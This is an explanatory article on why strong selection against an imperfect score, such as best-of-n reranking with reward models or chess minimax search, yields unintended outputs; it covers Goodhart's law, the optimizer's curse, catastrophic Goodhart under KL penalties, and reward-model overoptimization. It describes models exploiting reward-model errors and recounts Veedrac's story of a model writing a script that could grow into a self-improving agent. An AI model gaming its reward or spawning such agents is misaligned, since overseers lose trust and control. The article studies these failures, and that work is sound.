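# Strong selection against an imperfect criterion: why it yields extreme and unintended outputs

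## What selection against a criterion is, and why it needs no agent

Many computer systems generate a number of possible outputs, score each one with a formula or a trained model, and keep the highest scorer. Chess programs choose moves this way, and developers of language models use the same method to pick answers, translations and code. The score nearly always stands in for something that is hard to measure, such as whether an answer is correct and useful. When scores are inaccurate, strong selection favours outputs whose scores are too high, so the result can be worse or odder than one chosen by weaker selection. This can happen in a system that has no goals and makes no plans.

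Suppose an operator has a language model write 100 answers to each medical question. A second model scores each answer, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

Each of the 100 answers is a *candidate*. The *base distribution* is the set of probabilities with which the language model produces each possible answer before any selection. Most of that probability is on fairly ordinary answers, and a little is on very strange ones. The *proxy score* is the number from the second model. The second model is often a *reward model*, which developers train on human or synthetic preferences to score outputs. For tasks with a definite right answer, a *verifier*, such as a set of tests for a program, can score the answers instead. The *true value* of an answer is how good it is by the standard its users care about, which here might be whether a careful doctor would stand by it.

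The procedure itself goes by the name *best-of-n*, and also by reranking or rejection sampling:

1. Draw n candidates independently from the base distribution.
2. Compute the proxy score of each.
3. Return the candidate with the highest proxy score and discard the others.

None of these steps uses the true value. Step 3 treats an answer that scores 9 because it is right the same as one that scores 9 because the reward model misjudged it. Step 3 only compares n numbers, and no step requires an agent in the usual sense of a system that pursues a goal by acting and adjusts its actions to the results.

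A chess program fits the same description, although the classical kind contains no language model and no randomness. Its candidates are the legal moves, perhaps thirty or forty in an ordinary middlegame position. To score a move, the program follows the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on to some depth. It then applies an *evaluation function*, a formula or network that scores a position without searching further. A simple one counts material (a knight is worth about three pawns) and adds corrections for factors such as the safety of the king. The program works back from these scores to the candidate moves, assuming that each side picks the move that scores best for itself. This gives each candidate its proxy score, and the program plays the candidate with the highest one. A candidate's true value is whether it leads to a win, draw or loss under perfect play.

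A chess program doesn't fit this description exactly. It enumerates its moves instead of drawing them at random, so an analyst who wants a base distribution has to supply one, most simply by treating all legal moves as equally likely. Because the opponent also chooses moves, the search selects low scores at some levels of the tree and high scores at others. The program still has the same weakness, because 35 moves a turn lead to about 1.5 million positions after four half-moves, and it can play a bad move if its evaluation function is badly wrong about just a few of them in unlucky places.

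### Goodhart's law and its forms

Economists described this problem before computer scientists did. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which opens *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). Both versions are slogans that don't explain how the collapse happens or how bad it gets.

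*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Scott Garrabrant had proposed the list in an earlier post. His announcement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *New paper* (2018), quotes the paper's conclusion, which describes the subject as a class of "simple statistical misalignments" found in any algorithmic system used for optimization. On that description, the law applies to systems as simple as a sorting routine, as well as to robots that scheme.

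*Regressional Goodhart* is the shortfall that arises because selecting on a noisy score also selects for the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player available. In the medical case, the winning answer scored highest partly because it was good and partly because the reward model happened to overrate it, so such an answer is on average worse than its score suggests. Decision analysts call this disappointment the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* rates regressional Goodhart as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, since Bayesian reasoning gives the right discount for a noisy score. This discount corrects the estimate but often doesn't change the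 choice. If every candidate's score is equally noisy, and the noise is well behaved, the same candidate still comes first.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when the link between score and value breaks down at extreme scores. Suppose a reward model has learned from answers with zero to three references, and has correctly picked up that, among those answers, more references went with more accuracy. Now someone draws ten thousand answers, and the highest score goes to one with forty references, most of them invented. The reward model has extended a sound rule into a region where it no longer holds, which is a different fault from random noise in the score. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two faults to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. The problem does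 not appear in typical outputs, so a developer who checks the reward model only on those will miss it.

The harm also comes in degrees. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* studies a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. When the error follows a normal distribution, only a very weak form of the law holds. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a strong form holds, in which a higher score goes with a lower true value among the top-scoring candidates. The strong form is more worrying because extra selection under the weak form only wastes effort. Reward-model researchers use the term *overoptimization* for the regime in which the true value falls as the proxy score rises.

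The other two forms, causal and adversarial, matter less here. In the causal form, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes it, the proxy and the goal have no causal link, so changing one may not change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers are both longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better. The paper notes that in such experiments the effect would look much like the regressional form. The adversarial form requires somebody to game the proxy, whereas best-of-n can work without anyone doing so. The same paper did not expect the models it used to manipulate the score, but it warned that its results might stop holding once models became capable of doing so.

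### Selection pressure and how to measure it

*Selection pressure* is how far selection moves outputs away from the base distribution. The crudest measure of it is n, the number of candidates drawn. Another is the fraction of candidates that a procedure keeps, which suits methods that choose at random among the top few per cent (quantilizers, for example). Theorists mostly prefer the *KL divergence*, which measures in nats how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a distribution P after selection and a base distribution Q it is

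$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

the average, over the outputs that P produces, of the logarithm of how much likelier P makes each of them. It is zero when selection changes nothing. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is the natural one.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence has a simple closed form. A candidate's quantile u is the share of the base distribution with a lower proxy score. We assume for now that no two candidates share a score, so the quantile of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, $n\,u^{n-1}$.

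Because step 3 depends on nothing except rank, this density is also the factor by which best-of-n raises or lowers the probability of each candidate. At n = 100, a candidate at the 99th percentile becomes about 37 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. One at the 90th percentile, which most people would call a good answer, becomes about 0.003 times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of the factor over the winners gives

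$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du \;=\; \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u \;du \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

where the last step uses the fact that the remaining integral equals −1/n.

The formula gives 1.4 nats at n = 10, 3.6 nats at n = 100 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. Once n is large, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also lists the divergence in the other direction, from the base distribution to best-of-n, as n − 1 − log n, which is about 94 nats at n = 100. This number is so large because best-of-n almost never returns a candidate from the lower half, which the base distribution produces half the time.

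Language models produce discrete texts, so the same text can appear twice among the n draws. Two different texts can also receive the same score. With either kind of tie, the formula becomes an upper bound. If we attach a random number to every draw and use it to break ties, the formula is exact for the pair of text and random number. Discarding the random number cannot increase the divergence between the two distributions, so the divergence for the texts alone is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

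The gap can be large. If the model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, best-of-n tends towards always returning the better one. The true divergence then never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes using ε, the base probability of the answer that best-of-n returned, to estimate the divergence. Its first estimate is $\log\big[(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n)/\varepsilon\big]$. When ε is far above 1/n, this is close to log(1/ε), which does not grow with n. When ε is far below 1/n, it is close to log n, which is too high by (n − 1)/n, and the paper's second estimator corrects this. The simple formula works well for long answers, where each text is so improbable that repeats hardly matter, but it is useless for a yes-or-no question.

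The derivation doesn't depend on the quality of the score, so a perfect reward model and one that counts commas exert the same selection pressure at the same n (ties aside). They differ only in the true value of the winners. The density $n\,u^{n-1}$ never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make a candidate at most n times as likely as it was in the base distribution, however wrong its score.

### Is the danger in the optimization or in the agent?

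Best-of-n can return bad outputs without an agent because none of its three steps requires one. People who write about AI risk disagree, however, about whether outputs can be *dangerous* without an agent. Many attribute the danger to agents. Veedrac (2022) argued in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that it comes from how strongly the outputs are optimized.

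Veedrac makes the argument through a story about a text-prediction model that by stipulation has no wants, no memory between runs and no plans that outlast a single pass through the network. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model answers that they can be bought online. The owner asks for a better way, and the model returns a short script that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. Training had made the model good at producing effective answers, and calling a capable model repeatedly is an effective way to get things done, so no hidden motive is necessary to explain the script. The owner does not run it. Veedrac suggests that if the owner had, the resulting programs might have begun to coordinate and rewrite themselves until together they amounted to a self-improving agent.

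On this view, the agent is only the means by which capability produces effects. Veedrac added in the comments that being an agent does not make a dog dangerous, whereas something strongly optimized is close to danger even if it is not an agent.

The story is weak evidence because it assumes that a model has better intuition than any human ever has and that a long chain of improvised programs works. The catastrophe also comes about through an agent, as Veedrac acknowledges in calling the story, among other things, an allegory about agents that arise from systems that are not agents. That claim is weaker and more plausible than the one the title suggests.

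One commenter objected that most extremely optimized outputs are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom may take dangerous capabilities, but the output is just a number. The reply was that the number is safe because the space of possible answers is so narrow. Newton's method for finding the roots of an equation is harmless even though it optimizes very strongly, but a baseball optimized without limit for speed would be dangerous. This seems right, and it also applies to best-of-n, where how bad the winner can be depends on what the base distribution contains.

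Another commenter wrote that the claim "agency is orthogonal to optimization power" is clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms, and that the essay reads more like a story than an argument. (The phrase does not occur in the essay, though Veedrac accepted another reader's summary that contained it.) Veedrac answered that working out the steps of a plan is a different skill from carrying it out or wanting it carried out, and that agency is mostly a matter of the last two. The commenter replied that real systems also think while they act, so it is misleading to picture all the planning as coming first and agency as entering only at execution. Veedrac denied holding that picture, saying that the model in the story produces its actions one at a time, and that being able to think of a good next action still differs from being an agent that takes it. The commenter admitted to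 not having read the essay particularly carefully and apologized for seeming to question Veedrac's motives, but maintained the criticism of the position Veedrac had set out in the replies.

The objector's case is stronger for systems that learn long tasks by attempting them, because they develop the skill and the habit of acting together. With best-of-n, an operator can raise n from 10 to 60,000, which raises the selection pressure from 1.4 to 10 nats, without making the system any more of an agent. But the ceiling on that pressure also limits how much of Veedrac's scenario best-of-n could bring about. If the base distribution gives a catastrophic script a probability of one in a trillion, 60,000 draws raise the chance of returning it to at most six in a hundred million, even when the proxy score ranks it first. For the scenario to happen, either the base distribution must already make such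 scripts fairly likely, or the selection must be of a much stronger kind, such as the training that produced the model, where Veedrac locates it.

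## The mathematics of choosing the highest score

A candidate that wins on an imperfect score usually turns out worse than its score suggests. It is often still better than a candidate picked at random, but under some conditions it is no better, or even worse. Decision analysts worked out the mathematics of this shortfall years before anyone reranked the answers of a language model, and their results apply to reranking almost unchanged. The mathematics of when more selection lowers the true value is newer and depends much more on assumptions about the errors in the score.

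### Disappointment without bias

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the disappointment in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They consider a decision maker who chooses among several options based on a study that might cost $50,000. An option's true value is the figure the analysts would reach with unlimited time and money. Their estimates contain errors but no bias, meaning that if they could repeat the study many times, the estimates for each option would average out to its true value.

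*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints the simplest example, in which three options are all truly worth zero. Their estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero, even though each estimate is unbiased. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. A LessWrong post, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty options.

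The figures depend on the normal distribution, but the effect does not. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best (they may be the same). Write s for an estimate and v for a true value. Then $s_a \ge s_b$, because a won, and $v_a \le v_b$, because b is the best. Subtracting gives

$$s_a - v_a \;\ge\; s_b - v_b.$$

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and which option is truly best doesn't depend on them. The disappointment, on the left-hand side, therefore averages zero or more. This proof doesn't assume that the errors follow a particular distribution or are independent of one another.

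Three options of equal value are close to the worst case, because even perfect estimates of them would be equal. Smith and Winkler also tried true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but an error in their simulation made the disappointment look too small. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises it from 0.22 to 0.54 for a spacing of one standard deviation, at which the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The disappointment falls to 0.21 at a spacing of two standard deviations and 0.07 at three.

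Errors do less damage when the options share them. Suppose that two options are equally good, and that each estimate is too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the decision maker then picks an overrated option. If the two errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. Similarly, in best-of-n, a reward model that overrates every answer to a question by two points doesn't change which answer wins, because the two points cancel when the scores are compared in step 3. Only errors that differ between answers to the same question can change the winner.

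The decision maker may still have chosen well. In the example with three worthless options, no rule could have done better. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses this in a post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). He describes a planner who will face one of several situations, with two options in each. The planner picks the option with the higher estimate in every situation, then averages those estimates to value the plan as a whole. The choices are sensible, but the average overstates the plan's value, so a planner who used it to set a budget would overspend.

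### What a high score is worth

The candidates in best-of-n differ in true value, so a high score can reflect a good candidate as well as a lucky error. The share due to luck depends on how widely the true values vary compared with the errors.

Let the proxy score be S = V + X, where V is the true value, measured from the average of the base distribution, and X is the error. Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. We look for a number k such that V − kS is uncorrelated with S. Because V and X are independent, the covariance of V with S is simply Var(V), so k must satisfy

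$$\mathrm{Var}(V) - k\,\big(\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)\big) = 0.$$

V and S are jointly normal, and for such variables a zero correlation implies independence. Learning the score therefore leaves the average of V − kS where it was, at zero, and the expected true value of a candidate with score S is

$$E[V \mid S] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\;S.$$

This is the formula behind regressional Goodhart. If the true values and the errors both have variance 1, the fraction is one half, and a candidate is on average worth half its score. Best-of-n looks only at scores, so the rule applies to the winner as it does to any other candidate:

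| Candidates drawn | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average true value if scores had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The true value rises the whole way, even as the gap between score and true value widens from 1.1 to 2.7, so a widening gap does not by itself mean that selection is going wrong. Under these assumptions, drawing more candidates has no drawback except the extra computation. That computation is considerable, because the highest of n normal draws grows only about as fast as the square root of log n. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 takes a hundred times the work and adds 0.9 to the true value. Noise also increases the number of draws needed. An error-free score would reach a true value of 1.8 with about 16 candidates, while the noisy one needs 100.

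The straight-line rule requires normal distributions, and the fraction requires error and true value to be independent. If they are correlated, the numerator becomes Var(V) + Cov(V, X). A reward model that tends to overrate bad answers has a negative Cov(V, X). If that covariance is negative enough to outweigh Var(V), a higher score means a worse answer on average at every level of selection.

### Shrinkage, and when it changes the choice

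Smith and Winkler recommend applying this discount before choosing. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the true values, treats each estimate as a noisy measurement, and combines the two using Bayes' rule. When the prior and the noise are both normal, and the prior has mean m, this replaces a score S by m + k(S − m), which moves every score part of the way towards m. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. An operator who shrinks the scores in the table expects 1.8 from the best of 100 and gets 1.8 on average.

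The discount doesn't depend on n, although the disappointment does. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) gives a short proof that when the true values come from the prior and the estimates come from the true values, the posterior distribution is the same before and after selection. The procedure selects on the estimates, which the analyst already knows, so learning that a candidate won adds nothing about its true value. A larger n leads to more disappointment only because it produces higher winning scores, which already receive a larger discount.

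In the normal case, if all candidates share a prior and their scores are equally noisy, k is the same for each, so shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. Shrinkage can change which candidate is chosen when some scores are noisier than others.

A commenter on the LessWrong post gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The number on each lid is the true number of coins plus the result of one die roll minus another. For one box the dice had a single side, so the 50 on its lid is exact. For the other nine the dice had twenty sides, and the highest number on their lids is 60, but each of these boxes holds 45 coins. Someone who expected about 45 coins per box, with a standard deviation of 5, would shrink the 60 to roughly 49 and correctly take the box marked 50. In the medical case, a reward model might be much less reliable on long answers than on short ones. Shrinkage would then reduce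 the scores of long answers more, and a short answer could be chosen despite a lower original score.

The obvious objection is that somebody has to supply the prior. Ben-Haim raises it in his lecture notes, as do several commenters on the LessWrong post, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* makes the correction depend on a well-calibrated prior. Ben-Haim's alternative does without one. The decision maker fixes a lowest acceptable value q and picks the option whose estimate has the most room for error, measured by

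$$\frac{\text{estimate} - q}{\text{typical size of its error}}.$$

This too can favour a modest but reliable estimate over a high but unreliable one. Like shrinkage, though, it still picks the highest estimate when the errors are of equal size.

The objection is weaker for language models than for investments, because an operator can sample the base distribution freely. Experts could grade a few hundred answers, and comparing their grades with the proxy scores would give fair estimates of both variances. But the winner of 10,000 draws is typically a one-in-10,000 answer, and a few hundred graded answers will almost certainly include none that extreme. The operator therefore has to assume that the errors at extreme scores resemble those at typical scores.

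### Heavy-tailed errors

That assumption matters a great deal. If the true values are still normal with variance 1 but the errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped, extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. A candidate that scores 3 is then worth about 1.0 on average, and one that scores 10 is worth only about 0.4. A normal true value almost never gets near 10, while the error exceeds 10 about once in a thousand draws, so nearly all of a score of 10 must be error.

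In this example, the highest score is typically around 3 among 20 draws and around 10 among 1,000, so an operator who went from 20 draws to 1,000 would usually get a worse answer. Shrinkage would change the choice here even though every score is equally noisy, because a Bayesian who knew the distribution of the errors would choose an answer that scored 3 over one that scored 10.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that for every a > 0 it is eventually far greater than $e^{-ax}$. All other distributions are light-tailed.

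Suppose an operator accepts only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t, then gradually raises t. This is a reasonable model of best-of-n, where increasing n has much the same effect as raising the threshold. Suppose also that error and true value are independent. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the expected true value of the accepted candidates returns to the average of the base distribution as t rises, so in the limit selection gives no improvement. This result is called *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential, as a normal error's is, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

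#### Why a KL penalty does not help

The main target of the paper is a training method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers do not rerank finished answers. They adjust the language model itself so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly. To keep it from drifting into territory where the reward model is unreliable, they usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the base distribution. Training then aims to maximize

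$$E[U] - \beta\, D(P\,\|\,Q),$$

where U is the proxy score, P is the distribution of the trained model's answers, Q is the base distribution and β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a model that stays close to the base distribution cannot exploit the reward model's errors very far.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails when scores are heavy-tailed. For any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some model reaches an average score above the target within the budget. The construction raises the probability of scores above some high threshold t to c/t in total and leaves the rest of the distribution almost untouched. Those rare answers add at least c to the average. Their cost in KL divergence is at most about

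$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr_Q(U>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to nothing as t rises.

Suppose the base model produces a score above t with probability $t^{-3}$. A trained model that gives an answer scoring above 1,000 once in every hundred tries, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises its average score by at least about 10. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.15 nats. If it instead gives an answer scoring above 100,000 once in 10,000 tries, the average score again rises by at least about 10, but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. Someone who read a few hundred of that model's answers would probably not notice any difference from the base model.

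When the score has a light tail, a bounded KL divergence from the base model allows only a bounded gain in the average score, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. For example, if the base probability of a score above t is $e^{-t}$, the same two constructions each have a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however rare the extreme answers are. The same limit applies to the true value if it is light-tailed. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed, a model can therefore have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence, while its average true value is practically that of the base model. These results do not assume that error and true value are independent.

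Best-of-n cannot carry out the construction at small n. In the first of the two examples, training makes the model's extreme answers ten million times as likely, whereas best-of-n never multiplies a probability by more than n. But limiting KL divergence protects best-of-n no better than it protects the trained model, because best-of-n also selects for errors when they are heavy-tailed, as the threshold result implies.

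The theorem proves that such models exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues concede this, and think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence both grow during training, in which case the true value may rise as well. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence near a fixed target. They argue informally that a model that mixes ordinary answers with a few that exploit the reward model can raise its average score by making the exploits more extreme. To keep the KL divergence near the target, it must then produce either fewer exploits or worse ordinary answers. Once the exploits supply most of the score, producing fewer of them lowers the score much more than letting the ordinary answers get worse.

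A reward with an upper limit rules out catastrophic Goodhart, because an answer given with tiny probability can then add very little to the average reward. But a limit causes problems when the true value is also heavy-tailed. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, and a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek an enormous gain over a large one that already reaches the cap.

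#### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, a small one built on the language model Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. They had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts and found that Starling's scores for them were roughly normally distributed. They then fed both reward models 30,000 strings of random tokens. The Pythia model's scores looked normally distributed, while the distribution of Starling's was ambiguous.

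Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the study then searched for high-scoring strings directly, using a method developed for attacks on chatbots. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. The base model would write that string with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A model that returned it one time in a hundred would diverge from the base model by more than 13 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02, far less than plain selection gains for the same divergence.

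These results suggest that the score has a light tail, but the theorems concern the tail of the error. A light-tailed score normally means a light-tailed error, since extreme errors would produce extreme scores unless the true value cancelled them. Two models are a small sample, and the search did not cover every possible string (there are more than $10^{2000}$). Strictly speaking, a reward model that takes texts of limited length can give only finitely many different scores, so their distribution cannot be heavy-tailed. In practice, it matters whether scores look heavy-tailed over the range that selection can reach.

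#### Light tails without independence

It would be convenient if light tails settled the matter, but the proofs that promise unlimited true value also require the error to be independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this, and they show with an example how much depends on it. Let the true value be standard normal. The score is exact for every candidate whose true value is below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre ones in between, it carries a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The error is light-tailed and has no bias at any level of true value. Yet as the threshold rises, nearly all the candidates above it are mediocre ones with large errors, because a mediocre candidate reaches a score of 10 far more often than a truly excellent one does. (The authors give the limit of the expected true value as 0. It works out at 1, because mediocre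 candidates with a true value near 1 need the least help from the error, but either way the value stops growing.)

In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, true value eventually fell under continued optimization, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value, because answers that exploit a reward model may have features that users dislike. They allow that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors, or that the search missed heavy tails in the open models.

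### Correct answers against incorrect ones

If errors depend on true value, a theory has to specify how. This is easiest for questions with a definite right answer, where true value takes only two levels. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, model best-of-n on such questions as a competition between correct and incorrect answers. If a single answer is correct with probability p, n draws contain about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring answer is correct. For large n, the top score in each group comes from its upper tail, so the group with the stronger upper tail eventually supplies the highest score overall.

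What happens at small n can be quite different. Let a be the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. Two draws give a correct winner if both are correct, or if one is and it outscores the other, so accuracy at n = 2 is p² + 2p(1 − p)a. Subtracting the accuracy of a single draw leaves

$$p(1-p)(2a-1),$$

which is positive exactly when a exceeds one half. If both groups have normally distributed scores, this means that correct answers have the higher mean. The direction at large n depends on the standard deviations instead, and the two conditions combine into four phases:

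| Higher mean score | Larger standard deviation | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | rises towards 1 |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | falls at first, then rises towards 1 |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | rises at first, then falls towards 0 |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | falls towards 0 |

If the standard deviations are equal, in the long run the highest score comes from the group with the higher mean. Selection makes no difference only if the two distributions are identical.

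When accuracy rises and then falls as n grows, an operator who tests best-of-n only at small n will see it working and may miss the danger. This reversal can happen without heavy tails, since normally distributed errors are enough if their variance is larger for incorrect answers. In one set of experiments with real reward models, the scores of incorrect answers often had the larger variance. Heavy tails are also not always harmful. If the scores of correct answers have the heavier upper tail, drawing more answers eventually raises accuracy.

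Even when the correct answers have the stronger tail, the failure rate falls more slowly with n under an imperfect score than under a perfect verifier. With a perfect verifier, best-of-n fails only if every draw is incorrect, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially in n. With normally distributed scores, the failure rate shrinks roughly like a power of n. If the standard deviation of the correct answers' scores is twice that of the incorrect ones, the failure rate shrinks about as fast as $n^{-3}$.

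#### The crossover

For the dangerous phase, Yano and colleagues estimate the n at which the incorrect answers catch up. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is approximately μ + σ√(2 log m) when m is large. Write μc and σc for the correct answers, μw and σw for the incorrect ones, and ignore the factor p inside the logarithms. The two top scores are then equal when

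$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n} \;=\; \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n},$$

and solving for n gives

$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

When μc = 1, μw = 0 and σc = 1, a σw of 1.5 gives an exponent of 2 and an n* of about 7. Reducing σw to 1.25 raises the exponent to 8 and n* to about 3,000. A modest improvement in how consistently the reward model scores incorrect answers therefore raises the crossover by a factor of about 400.

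The paper describes n* as a rough scale, not the n with the best accuracy, and warns that the approximation is unreliable below n = 32, so the figure of 7 means little more than "almost at once". Exact calculations for the two cases, assuming that half of all single answers are correct, show how n* compares with the best n. With σw = 1.5, accuracy rises from 50% to a peak of about 64% near n = 5, which is close to n*, and falls to about 45% by n = 100, lower than with no selection. With σw = 1.25, accuracy peaks at about 74% near n = 30 and falls to about 63% at n = 3,000. In this second case, an operator who used n* as the recommended number of draws would generate a hundred times too many answers and get a worse result.

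The same calculation gives the probability that a single answer is correct. With σw = 1.5, this probability peaks at 0.69 for a score of 1.8, then falls to 0.37 at a score of 4 and 0.12 at 5. An operator who knew both distributions would therefore choose the answer with the score nearest 1.8 rather than the one with the highest score.

In practice nobody knows the distributions that well, and n* is very sensitive to them. If the operator believes σw is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 260 draws if the true value is 1.3, and at about 270,000 if it is 1.2. The formula also assumes that scores stay normal far out in the tail. A long-run winner exists for a much wider range of continuous distributions, but the crossover has to be recalculated for each.

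## Chess engines and the errors of their evaluation functions

Chess programs have chosen moves by strong selection on an imperfect score since the 1950s, and researchers have kept a long record of the resulting errors. In theory, under simple assumptions, searching deeper should make a program choose worse moves, and this does happen in some artificial games. But in chess, deeper search has nearly always improved play.

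### How one wrong score decides a move

The classical method of working back from scored positions to a move is called *minimax search*, because the program takes the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Programmers measure the depth of the search in plies (a ply is one move by one side) and call the positions where it stops leaves.

Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The numbers are in pawns, and positive ones favour White.

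| Leaf | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, first reply | +1 | +1 |
| A, second reply | +3 | +3 |
| B, first reply | −4 | +2 |
| B, second reply | +5 | +5 |

Black will choose whichever reply is worse for White, so the true value of A is +1 and that of B is −4. The evaluation function is exact for three leaves and six pawns too high for the fourth. The search therefore scores B at +2, selects it over A, and leaves White four pawns down.

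White would still have played A if the function had instead overvalued any one of the other three leaves by six pawns. For example, overvaluing the second reply to B changes nothing, because Black would choose the first reply anyway. Best-of-n has no opponent whose choices filter out such errors, so overvaluing any bad candidate by enough gets it selected.

### Losses pushed past the horizon

Stopping at a fixed depth creates errors even when the evaluation function counts correctly. If White's queen can take a defended rook, a one-ply search stops after the capture and counts a rook gained, because Black's recapture of the queen lies one ply further on. Claude Shannon, who wrote the first serious paper on computer chess in 1950, warned that simple evaluation functions work only in "relatively quiescent positions", as *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) recounts. Programmers responded with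 *quiescence search*. When a line reaches the depth limit in the middle of an exchange, the program follows the captures until the position is quiet before scoring it.

This leaves a gap between the main search, which considers every move, and the extension, which considers only captures. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) coined the term *horizon effect* for the errors that arise when the rules for stopping a search interact with the evaluation function. His doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), works through a three-ply search of a position where Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. The bishop stands on a4 in the version retold in ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*.

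1. The program tries retreating the bishop to b3. Black advances a pawn to c4, White makes some third move, and the quiescence search finds that Black captures the bishop.
2. The program then tries advancing a pawn to e5, which Black has to answer by taking it. Now White retreats the bishop to b3, and the three plies are used up.
3. No capture wins the bishop at this point. Black's threat is the quiet pawn move to c4, which the quiescence search ignores, so the program scores the bishop as saved at the cost of a pawn.
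4. On the next turn the threat is still there. The program looks for something else to give up that is worth less than a bishop, and finds a rook sacrifice that wins back a bishop.

Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a comfortable lead into a hopeless position. With 35 moves a turn, there are about 43,000 three-ply lines. Even if an evaluation function scores most of them sensibly, the search selects one in which the loss falls just past the search limit, because that line has the best score. Random noise would not produce this so reliably, since the error occurs in a predictable place that White can reach at will.

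The programmer Richard Greenblatt devised an early fix that extended any promising new line by two plies to check that its advantage lasted. Berliner pointed out that this catches only threats that take one move. He designed his own program, CAPS-II, to apply the same rules throughout the search. It searched ten plies deep when the best programs searched five, but by his own account it did not play a good complete game.

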